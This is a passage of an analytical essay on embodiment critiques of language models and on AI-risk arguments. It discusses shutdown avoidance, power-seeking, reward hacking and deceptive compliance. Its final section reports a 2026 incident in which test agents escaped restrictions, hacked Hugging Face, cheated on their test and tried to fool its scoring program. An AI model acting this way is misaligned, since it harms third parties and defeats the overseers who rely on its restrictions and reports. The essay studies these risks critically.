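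In her most recent statements, Hayles again emphasizes the differences. According to the description of Disintegrator's podcast interview *LONGUE DURÉE II Pt. 1 (w/ N. Katherine Hayles)* (2026), she thinks language models produce only a computational simulation of natural language. This view is close to Cayley's, though she still considers the models cognitive. She also expects future computers to work more like living tissue, using continuous quantities instead of digital ones.

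Hayles also calls bacteria cognitive, so applying the word to language models doesn't commit her to saying that they understand James as a person would. Nor does it support Moravec's argument, which needed to show that one particular person would still exist after the surgeon had emptied his skull.

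## 2020–2026: Testing embodiment critiques against language models

Hayles attributes some of the mistakes of language models to their never having had a body. Other critics go further and say that a machine without a body can't think at all. That objection can mean several different things:

1. Competence: a machine without a body will never be generally capable.
2. Meaning: it may produce sentences, but it can't understand them or mean anything by them.
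3. Consciousness: it can't have experiences.
4. Matter: information never exists apart from some physical thing.

A person can accept any of these claims and reject the others. Chess programs beat every human player, but hardly anyone thinks they understand what a king is or care about losing it. The claims also need different evidence, because a machine's score on a task can show that it is competent but not that it feels anything.

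### Competence

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus defended the competence claim in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), when most AI researchers were writing rules for computers to follow. He argued that people manage everyday life through skills they can't reduce to rules, and that they acquire these skills by having bodies and needs. For example, someone who rides a bicycle well can seldom write instructions that would keep a beginner upright. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued that what a creature perceives depends on how it can move and act. On their theory, a living body thinks by interacting with its surroundings, so a computer that only processes descriptions of a ready-made world leaves out most of what thinking involves.

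*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes a kind of truce that these arguments led to. Machines could outdo people wherever programmers could state the rules, while open conversation, humour and everyday errands such as grocery shopping remained human abilities. Language models ended the truce by learning to converse and explain jokes. Dreyfus was largely right about the limits of explicit rules, since these models learn from examples instead, but he was wrong to think that a machine without a body could not hold an ordinary conversation.

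The strongest systems of 2026 do much more than converse. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set in September 2026. In software, Anthropic (2026) says in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. This is the company's own count, and it doesn't measure how hard the work was. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who posed the questions rejected both results.

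Interactive puzzles come closer to what Dreyfus had in mind, because nobody tells the player the rules. Barandiaran and Almendros could still cite one such test, ARC-AGI-3, as easy for people and hard for language models. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the full version in March 2026, the best model scored about half a per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in its context. The difference shows how much performance on the test depends on note-keeping, which does not require a body.

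A defender of Dreyfus can reply that these systems got their skill from text written by people with bodies. This is a good explanation of where the skill came from, but anyone who makes this argument concedes that a machine can have the skill without having a body.

Beaulieu and Kriegman doubt that physical movement teaches a machine anything it could not learn from a large enough set of recorded observations. They accept that a robot can collect useful observations for itself, and may learn faster that way, but they consider movement indispensable only for problems that involve moving.

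The competence claim holds up best on those problems. Most leading models now process pictures as well as text, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). To control a robot, engineers take such a model, add a part that produces movements, and train it on recordings of robots at work, but they have few recordings. For π0, a well-known robot model from 2024, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists about 10,000 hours from seven kinds of robot, or about fourteen months of continuous recording, plus a shared collection. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years, according to *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). So robots may lag because engineers have so little to train them on, not because only a living body can learn to move.

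*Mantis* (2025) reports that training a model on robot data often makes it worse at following instructions, because the new training overwrites the links between pictures and words that the model had already learned. If bodily experience deepened understanding, this training should make the model better. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) argues that a robot's movement can be close to the recorded one and still not do what the instruction meant. For example, a hand that travels one centimetre too far may push a cup it was supposed to touch. Engineers usually reward a robot model for staying a short distance from the recorded movement, and assume that this will also keep it to the meaning of the instruction. Both problems come from current training methods, so they are weak evidence against the embodiment theorists, but they do show that adding a body doesn't automatically improve understanding.

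### The octopus and the parrot

The best-known argument about meaning comes from a 2020 paper by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In their thought experiment, two people live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which has never seen either island, taps the cable and studies the patterns in the messages. Once it can predict one person's replies, it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. The other islander doesn't notice while they exchange small talk. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from the few sticks she has. The octopus doesn't know what to tell her because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

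Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker wants to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares their argument with an older problem from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which a person tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, but every definition leads only to more words she doesn't know.

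In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave the argument its slogan when they called a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. Most of their paper was about other matters, including the energy that training uses and the prejudices in internet text.

The octopus argument has done badly as a prediction about behaviour. The octopus had access only to two people's messages, whereas a language model has learned from a vast amount of writing about bears, sticks and weapons, and can give the islander sensible advice. Bender and Koller also argued that no model trained purely on language could complete "Three plus five equals", but GPT-3 was adding two-digit numbers by the end of 2020.

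As a claim about understanding, the argument is harder to refute, because its supporters can say that good advice is still only a pattern of words. One reply is that the patterns among words resemble the patterns among things. People keep kettles near stoves, so "kettle" often appears near "stove". According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), this resemblance gives a model's words their meaning. One objection is that a traveller using a map with no place names may be unable to tell which town is which, even if every distance is right. But once she has identified two or three towns, she can work out the rest. A model that also learns from labelled pictures has similarly matched many words to things. The original argument was about systems trained only on text, so it no longer applies directly to most leading models.

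*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) makes a more modest objection. A language model can learn how people talk about quenching thirst, but it has never been thirsty, so its words probably aren't meaningful *to* it. This may well be right, but words being meaningful to a speaker in this sense is different from the speaker knowing what they mean. A doctor, for example, can know exactly what a patient means by labour pains without having had any.

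### What models learn about the senses from text

Researchers have tested how much a language model can learn from text about a world it has never sensed. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the arrangement of colour words inside language models with the arrangement of colours in human perception, and found a partial match. Later studies, described in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (Milano and Nolfi, 2026), found that models track where things are as a story unfolds and can judge which actions are possible in a situation. These results show that text contains some information about colour and space, but they leave open how much.

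In a much broader comparison, Xu and colleagues asked four models to rate about 4,442 words and compared the answers with ratings from thousands of people. Some ratings measured general qualities, such as how exciting a word is. Others measured how much people experience what the word refers to through a sense such as smell, or through actions with a body part such as the torso. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from pictures.

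People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues asked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The last column shows the number of cases in which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Type of question | Number of questions | Cases in which a model held its own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General qualities | 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 6 | 4 of 24 |
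| Bodily actions | 5 | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes in the bottom two rows. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports correlations between the models' word rankings and people's, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored above 0.90 on how good or bad a word is. GPT-3.5 scored 0.38 and GPT-4 scored 0.58 on how closely a word relates to actions with the foot or leg.

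Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on action. People may seldom write about how they move, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The study can't separate these explanations. It suggests that training on pictures helps, because GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on questions closely related to sight. How closely a question related to sight accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains, and about 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, but a general improvement wouldn't explain why the gains were largest for sight.

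An experiment by Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, complicates both conclusions. They started with GPT-4o-mini, which can process pictures, yet its ratings for sight correlated slightly negatively with people's. After they retrained it on human ratings of 2,358 words, the match between its overall arrangement of words and the human one rose from 0.19 to 0.72. The original model rated "shouter" much the same for every sense and body part, while the retrained one rated it high for hearing and the mouth. A version trained only on Dutch ratings for the senses also improved on English words, and even on bodily actions, which its training had left out.

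The model had no body, so a body isn't necessary to close most of this gap. But the model may have learned more about how people answer surveys than about what shouting is like. A version retrained on questions and answers improved much less when it had to give ratings, which suggests that much of the benefit was specific to the rating task. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that people blind from birth learn, from what others tell them, most of what sighted people know about how animals look, though their answers differ on colour. Few people would say that someone blind from birth doesn't know what "tiger" means.

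Ratings also tell a model which feature to consider. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, removed that hint. They gave 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, 293 abstract nouns such as "justice" and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind. They sorted the answers into types and compared them with people's:

| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Estimated correlation between groups of people |
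| --- | --- | --- |
| List what comes to mind | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Rate words on 14 named features | 0.76 | 0.89 |

When listing freely, the models gave more word associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states. Larger models were better at the ratings but not reliably better at the lists. Translation could explain part of the gap, since the original list of words was in German, but a second experiment based on different human data gave a similar result. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models have much of the information about feelings and senses but don't draw on it as people do. This is a real difference between models and people, but it isn't a failure to understand "justice", because a lawyer and a child would also list different things.

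In *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026) used simpler words. Ava and Irie stand at opposite ends of a long table with three plates of fruit, one near each of them and one in the middle. Ava says, "Eat that plate of fruit." To work out which plates still have fruit, a reader has to imagine standing where Ava stands. Wang and colleagues asked 320 people such questions, half of them in English and half in Chinese. About 97 per cent of the answers followed one of two sensible patterns, with either a near plate or a far one emptied. English speakers were less consistent when the other person was speaking, and Chinese speakers were divided about what "that" referred to.

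Five models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not reliably distinguish "this" from "that", and they showed no difference between the languages. The people could not see the fruit either, since the table was imaginary, but they had a lifetime's experience of reaching for things. This is some of the best evidence that having a body helps with meaning, though it covers only a few words and models their makers have since replaced.

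Milano and Nolfi took the opposite approach, training a small network to move around a simulated grid of coloured balls, boxes and keys in response to 108 instructions, such as "pick up the blue key". The network started with no knowledge of the words and learned them only through the actions they called for. Yet its internal arrangement of the instructions came to resemble those in several large language models, almost as closely as those models resemble each other. This suggests that acting and reading can teach the same distinctions. But every instruction combined an action, a colour and an object, so any system that kept these apart would produce a similar arrangement. The resemblance might not hold in a less orderly setting, such as a kitchen.

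### Meaning within language

Leif Weatherby rejects an assumption behind most of these tests, that words get their meaning from something outside language. His book *Language Machines* (2025) draws on the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a word gets its value from its differences from other words. English has both "sheep" and "mutton", while French uses "mouton" for both, so "sheep" and "mouton" have different values even when they refer to the same animal. Kirschenbaum (2025), in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*, explains that Weatherby considers a speaker's intention to communicate only a secondary property of language. Poets have long used words in ways that don't depend on reference. A language model also works with relations among words, so Weatherby thinks it produces language in the full sense, whether or not anyone intends a meaning.

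He calls the opposing view "remainder humanism", and wants to stop treating language as exclusively human. If the human is defined as whatever machines can't yet do, the definition has to change each time engineers make progress. Hayles's conclusion that ambiguity and metaphor remain human is open to the same criticism.

Weatherby's theory is better at explaining how a model can write a good sonnet than at explaining why the islander needs to know about bears. When she asks what to do with the sticks, it matters a great deal whether the words in the reply correspond to the sticks. Kirschenbaum also notes that the book seems to assume Indo-European languages and draws examples only from English and German. Weatherby and Bender agree that fluent language doesn't require a speaker who intends something. Bender concludes that the output isn't meaningful, while Weatherby thinks meaning never depended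 on the speaker as much as people thought.

### Consciousness

None of these experiments tests whether a language model is conscious. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) asks whether people could make sense of the idea of consciousness in a chatbot like those of early 2024, which handled only text and kept no memory between conversations. He calls such systems disembodied but not immaterial, since they run on computers in data centres. They lack a body in one place, through which they could perceive and act continuously in a world they share with others.

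Shanahan describes two strange features of chatbots. A chatbot produces its answer piece by piece, and an operator could pause the computation between two words for a week without changing the answer. Nobody could pause a cook this way while boiling milk. It is also unclear whether the chatbot's "I" refers to the trained network, which conducts many conversations at once, or to a single conversation, which exists only while someone is having it. Anyone can copy or edit the transcript of that conversation and continue it with a different network.

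Shanahan draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein and on Buddhist thought to conclude that there is no hidden fact about whether such a system is conscious. People learned to use the word "conscious" among other creatures with bodies. They may come to apply it to chatbots, as they have long spoken of ghosts and angels, but he thinks such talk would aim at poetic rather than literal truth.

Shanahan argues persuasively that the ordinary idea of a self fits a chatbot badly, but it doesn't follow that there is no fact about its experience. As he mentions, David Hume and others failed to find a lasting self in human beings either, and Hume presumably still felt pain. The fact that a chatbot can be paused and copied doesn't settle the matter, because an uploaded person could be too. Egan's fictional Copy, whose moments ran out of order, noticed nothing wrong. A critic who thinks consciousness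 needs a living body has to explain what the body contributes, and Shanahan's argument doesn't provide that explanation.

### The bodies that language models have

Barandiaran and Almendros follow Varela's tradition but ask about agency, which is easier to define than consciousness. They set three conditions for an autonomous agent, and a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets them all:

- It makes and maintains itself, and so separates itself from its surroundings.
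- Some things are good or bad for it, because without food it will fall apart.
- It is the source of what it does. A patient whom a nurse turns over in bed moves, but doesn't act.

ChatGPT fails the first two conditions, since people build and maintain it and a wrong answer does it no harm. It comes closer to the third when engineers connect it to programs that let it plan, use tools and give itself further instructions. Barandiaran and Almendros therefore call it a "library-that-talks". This verdict conflicts with Hayles's five criteria for cognition less than it seems to, since she accepts that language models don't maintain themselves. The verdict also implies no limit on what such a system can do. In 2026, AI agents that met none of the biological conditions took actions nobody had authorised. Barandiaran and Almendros warn against assuming that the risks will fade once everyone realises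 language models are only statistical machines.

Like Pasandi and Pasandi, they count a model's training text, interfaces and computers as kinds of body. They point out that "corpus", the usual term for the text, is Latin for body. This stretches the word far beyond what critics mean when they say that thought needs a body, but the list makes the claim about matter concrete.

That claim is true, as Landauer had already shown, and the electricity that language models use makes it obvious to the people who build them. Epoch AI (2026), in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, puts the largest operating AI data center at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. The stochastic parrots paper cited an estimate that one unusually compute-intensive training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average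 person.

Training language models also involves physical work. In 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in Time that workers in Kenya had earned less than two dollars an hour reading descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train ChatGPT to avoid such material. Barandiaran and Almendros call this kind of labour an "embodiment of care". The workers' role supports Stone's point about the labour behind virtual reality.

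These costs affect who controls a model, even though they don't make it less capable. Barandiaran and Almendros observe that for about forty years a teenager with a personal computer could do much the same things as a large corporation. Now only a few organisations can afford to train the most powerful models, and those organisations decide what the models learn and how they behave. Rulers and employers have always depended on people who might refuse an order, and Barandiaran and Almendros fear that this dependence will weaken once machines can do the work.

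## 2014–2026: Does the cultural reading answer the technical argument?

Barandiaran and Almendros fear what a few organisations might do with machines that obey them. People who make the technical argument fear machines that obey nobody. The argument took its present form between 2007 and 2014, in the work of the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and then of Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to a wide public. A more recent statement is MIRI's *The Problem*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation that Yudkowsky helped to found, published in February 2025. Put together, these writers argue as follows:

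1. An AI can be highly capable whatever its goals are.
2. Whatever its goals are, an AI can usually achieve more if it has more resources and nobody switches it off.
3. Developers don't know how to specify the goals they intend, or how to make an AI adopt them.
4. AI systems may become capable enough to defeat people who try to stop them.

A person can accept all four premises and still think that no mind could leave its brain. But the cultural histories might give reasons to doubt the premises, since their defenders don't always notice what they have assumed.

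### Capability and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the term "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end. A machine could have a great deal of this skill and use it only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

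Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to answer the natural objection that such a clever machine would realise that counting sand is pointless. Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man might still be very good at arranging to see his dentist on Tuesdays. Bostrom's claim is about this kind of competence, and a critic who says that true intelligence includes wisdom is using "intelligence" in a different sense. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist. Neither philosopher shows that a dangerous goal is likely, and Bostrom adds that the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a machine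 any particular goal.

Hayles might suspect Bostrom of separating intelligence from purpose, much as others separated information from matter. In living things, intelligence and purpose do develop together, since a bacterium is good at finding sugar because it needs sugar. But a machine doesn't need sugar, company or sleep. Anyone who thinks human aims come from having a human body should therefore be especially doubtful that a machine will share them. Bostrom mentions uploading as one way a machine might acquire human motives, though he warns that the copying could corrupt them. On his account, an upload's motives might be easier to predict than those of a machine built from scratch.

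Bostrom also accuses others of projection. He quotes Yudkowsky on the covers of old science fiction magazines, where a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found her attractive and apparently assumed that an insect would too. Chiang makes a similar accusation against people who expect a machine to be ruthless, but the accusation applies equally to people who expect it to be kind.

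### Resources and shutdown

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) describes a chess-playing robot. It can't play chess if it is turned off, so if it can foresee this, it has a reason to stop anyone from turning it off. It also has reasons to acquire more computers and to prevent anyone from changing its goal. Unless its designers are careful, Omohundro says, it will behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper on which he based the talk, defines such drives as tendencies that will be "present unless explicitly counteracted".

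Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading. Most people fill in a tax return to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, not because they have a drive to do it. Even a modest goal can have large consequences. A machine that had to make exactly 32 paperclips might go on collecting resources so that it could keep checking the count.

None of this requires the machine to resent anyone. MIRI points out that the chess program Stockfish captures its opponent's pieces without hating them. *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* includes a reply on MIRI's behalf to someone who wanted more attention to consciousness. The reply accepts that consciousness matters but treats it as separate from intelligence. Explaining the fear as a slaveholder's bad conscience therefore suits Wiener's clever Greek slave but doesn't apply to the chess robot.

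A historian could still fairly ask why Omohundro's robot resembles a businessman. Omohundro took his account of rationality from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can keep buying tickets for ever without ending up better off. Omohundro expects a self-improving machine to remove such inconsistencies until it behaves like a "rational economic agent". This agent has clear goals and accumulates property to achieve them, so it closely resembles Macpherson's self-owning individual.

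The resemblance is a good reason to check whether machines have to become like this. Bostrom had already doubted part of that claim, because an agent that nobody is trying to cheat loses little by being inconsistent. He also didn't assume a self-contained individual. He suggested that software agents might copy themselves and swap memories until they formed a "functional soup", much like the community mind that Moravec predicted for uploaded people. In such a population, the survival of a goal could matter more than the survival of any individual. The premise about resources and shutdown therefore doesn't depend on the liberal self that Hayles criticises.

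The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the premise itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help an agent to achieve a wide range of goals.
- Many intelligent agents will pursue power.
- They will pursue so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Predicting a catastrophe requires the claim about permanent loss of control, but many writers state only that power would be useful.

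In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the matter on a mathematical footing by counting the goals that an agent might have. A simplified case shows the idea. Suppose that an agent can shut down, which leads to one future, or carry on, which lets it choose among n others. If it ranks all these futures and every ranking is equally likely, its favourite will require it to carry on in

n / (n + 1)

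of cases. With 99 other futures, it will prefer to carry on 99 times in 100.

Thorstad replies that designers could use the same arithmetic to make the agent harmless. They could add a place called Dreamland, which the agent can enter but never leave, and fill it with thousands of ways of counting sheep. By Turner's method, most agents would then go to Dreamland. Thorstad accepts that a clever agent would see all this sheep-counting as much the same as being switched off, but he points out that the number of available futures then no longer predicts what the agent will do. He could rob, blackmail or murder an old lady who needs help crossing the street. There are more ways to hurt her than to help her, but this doesn't make him likely to hurt her, because his values weren't chosen at random.

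This is a strong objection to the counting argument, and it doesn't depend on any theory of why people fear machines. It also shows how important training is. Thorstad leaves the old lady's purse alone because of his values, and a machine will hold back in the same way only if its developers have managed to give it similar values.

### Intended goals

Researchers have collected many small examples of machines that learned the wrong thing. In one that Thorstad describes, an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

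The people who rewarded the tomato agent made the same kind of mistake as Wiener's factory owner, who asked for something he didn't quite want. The agent with the keys had a sensible reward, but learned to pursue something that had only accompanied that reward in training. MIRI thinks this is the more fundamental problem, and compares it to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but they acquired a taste for sweet and fatty food, which served them well until they invented junk food. Engineers also can't reliably tell by inspecting a network which goals it has learned.

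Thorstad answers that these agents were very simple and that language models understand what people mean. He tested this with a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused and gave the right moral reasons. MIRI replies to this kind of evidence that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values. A dishonest cashier, for example, can explain why stealing is wrong. Thorstad's test is good evidence that such a model won't misunderstand a request by taking it too literally, but it doesn't show how the model will behave when breaking a rule would help it finish a task.

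The difficulty of instilling goals in a machine doesn't depend on whether minds can leave bodies, and the cultural critics give reasons to take the problem more seriously. Adam found that the makers of Cyc mistook the common sense of educated professionals for everybody's. Similarly, a company might give a machine exactly the goals it intended, and people elsewhere might still have good reason to object to them.

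### Enough capability

MIRI's researchers see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. In three days, AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to outplaying every human. Transistors switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons fire. MIRI asks its readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times as fast as people do, so that they get through about two hundred years of thinking every week.

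Critics have good reason to distrust the idea that intelligence is a single quantity, like height, that a machine can simply have more of. Some of the psychologists who popularised ranking people by one number were eugenicists, and AI systems don't fit on such a scale. For example, language models that could write working programs also muddled "this" and "that". MIRI accepts part of this point, since it expects weak AI systems to have a strange mixture of subhuman and superhuman skills.

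The objection is strongest against the idea of an intelligence explosion, because a system may get better at writing software without getting better at everything else that progress requires. MIRI concedes that a civilisation thinking ten thousand times as fast might not develop technology ten thousand times as fast, just as a faster car doesn't shorten the time a shopper spends in the supermarket. But an AI could be dangerous if it were very good at only a few things, such as planning, persuading people and breaking into computers. It can also do a great deal without hands, by using computers and by paying or deceiving people.

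Some people also expect disaster without expecting machines to rebel. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, which would make dangerous technologies easier to create. This argument would still apply if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. He thinks many people find a rogue machine implausible and therefore mistakenly dismiss the risk of extinction altogether.

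In the version of the argument that Thorstad takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, one premise is that people will have strong incentives to build such systems. The cultural histories bear most directly on this premise, because it is a claim about people that historians can help to test. Gebru and Torres argue that companies are racing towards AGI partly because their founders believe in a promised future. If so, a change in the founders' beliefs might slow the race. Moravec's attitude suggests a different danger, because someone who looks forward to machines replacing people has less reason to build them carefully. Cultural history can therefore change an estimate of how likely people are to build a dangerous machine, but it does not show that the machine would be safe.

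### When the origin of a belief matters

Rejecting a belief just because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. A historian might correctly trace the snake back to alchemists' drawings, but chemists later found much better evidence for the ring than the dream.

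A belief's origin does matter when it is the only reason for holding the belief. Suppose a woman expects a storm because her barometer points to "stormy", then discovers that the needle has been stuck for years. It would have pointed there in any weather, so she no longer has a reason to expect a storm. The philosopher Guy Kahane set out the general form of such debunking arguments in 2011. A debunker has to explain what caused someone's belief and show that the cause doesn't depend on whether the belief is true. If the argument succeeds, the belief is unjustified but may still be true.

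Most symptom readings of the fear of AI explain the fear without showing that people would have it whether or not AI was dangerous. They work best against someone who fears machines only because of films. If someone relies on the four premises, a critic has to address those premises. A review in Lawfare does this with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The reviewer considers their thesis unproven because three questions remain open: how hard it is to align an AI with human aims, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

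Critics who find a religious plot in AI forecasts have a better debunking argument, provided they apply it to the predicted order of events and the forecasters' confidence. Anyone who has absorbed the plot that Thelot describes may expect a cataclysm followed by paradise, whatever is happening in the laboratories, so critics have reason to ask for independent evidence on both points. MIRI's leaders, for example, put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments don't soon take aggressive action. But the plot's influence is no reason to doubt technical premises, such as the premise that a chess robot can't play chess while it is switched off.

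*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to the same book, and its title is a fair complaint about part of the case. MIRI argues that a superintelligence with bad goals would behave well until it had a chance to seize power. If so, good behaviour can't reassure anyone, just as his colleagues' protests couldn't reassure Kubie. Unlike Kubie, though, researchers can look for other evidence, for instance by studying a network's internal workings, although MIRI thinks they are still far from understanding them.

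The philosopher Amia Srinivasan argued in 2019 that histories of ideas undermine beliefs less effectively than people hope, and suggested asking what the ideas do in the world. Matthieu Queloz, in *The Practical Origins of Ideas* (2021), argues that a history can also support an idea by tracing it to a need that people still have. The wish to keep a powerful machine under control might pass this test, since mill workers also needed a way to stop the machinery. This would support the wish, but not any particular forecast about AI.

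Culture also affects how much evidence there is. Eglash reports that in 1966 the mathematician Steve Smale learned that he was losing government funding for his research on nonlinear dynamics, the field that includes chaos theory. He was also under subpoena from the House Un-American Activities Committee for his left-wing activism. If mathematicians then knew little about chaos, politics may have been part of the reason, and their ignorance was not evidence that chaos was rare. Much of the evidence about the most powerful AI systems comes from the companies that sell them, so historians and sociologists have good reason to study how those companies choose what to investigate and publish.

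### Present harms and optimism

Srinivasan's question about what ideas do leads to one of the critics' most serious complaints, that fear of future machines distracts people from what AI is doing now. Workers in Kenya, for example, have already read descriptions of abuse for OpenAI. In an Atlantic article quoted by Religion News Service, Adam Becker says that people who predict destruction "serve the same interests" as those who think superintelligence will solve every problem. He thinks even people who sincerely predict doom encourage the enthusiasm they are trying to challenge. Thorstad adds that money and effort spent on the future threat could go to poverty, global health or climate change instead.

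This is a good reason for governments and donors to ask how they divide their attention, but the right division depends partly on how likely the disaster is. The danger may be growing even if they spend too much on it and too little on other problems. Some measures would help with both kinds of problem. MIRI wants governments to create an "off switch" for the most advanced AI projects, and says it would also be useful in smaller emergencies, such as a wave of automated misinformation during an epidemic.

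Optimism is as easy to diagnose as fear. In his 1950 paper, Turing described a "heads in the sand" objection from people who hope machines can't think because the consequences would be too dreadful. He expected it to be common among intellectuals, since they value thinking highly, and he thought they needed consolation more than refutation. A critic could diagnose Barnett and colleagues similarly, since they run a company that aims to automate work and wrote their essay in answer to people who had told them it would destroy the world. Noble's history could also explain why engineers trust that they will solve the problem in time. These diagnoses may all be correct, but they don't show that the optimists are wrong, and a critic who accepts this can't use the same kind of diagnosis to dismiss people who are afraid.

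### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit weaknesses in software, using fewer safeguards than in its public products, and had tried to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around these restrictions, set up an unauthorised message board, and searched other people's systems for answers to their test. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, which gives less reason to suspect that OpenAI was only trying to make its products seem powerful.

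OpenAI invited outsiders to examine what the agents had done. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at the company (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that about 1,200 agents used the message board. They worked out how to cheat on every task in the test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats. Much of this effort was pointless because, by OpenAI's account, many agents were trying to satisfy a check that the program didn't make.

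The incident bears most clearly on the premise that developers can't reliably instil the goals they intend. OpenAI found that training had reinforced some of the cheating, and that agents rarely gave up even when a task looked impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents' written reasoning also poses a problem for Thorstad's reply about language models. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but then pointed out that the goal was a solution. Another wrote that it shouldn't harm real systems and paused, until another agent told it to go ahead and set a deadline. So at least some of the agents understood the rule, and the group attacked anyway.

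The evidence about power is more mixed. The agents collected passwords and access that would be useful for many purposes, and some stopped work on their own tasks to do so. This supports Thorstad's claim that intelligent agents may pursue power, but not the claim that they will pursue enough to take permanent control from humanity. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious.

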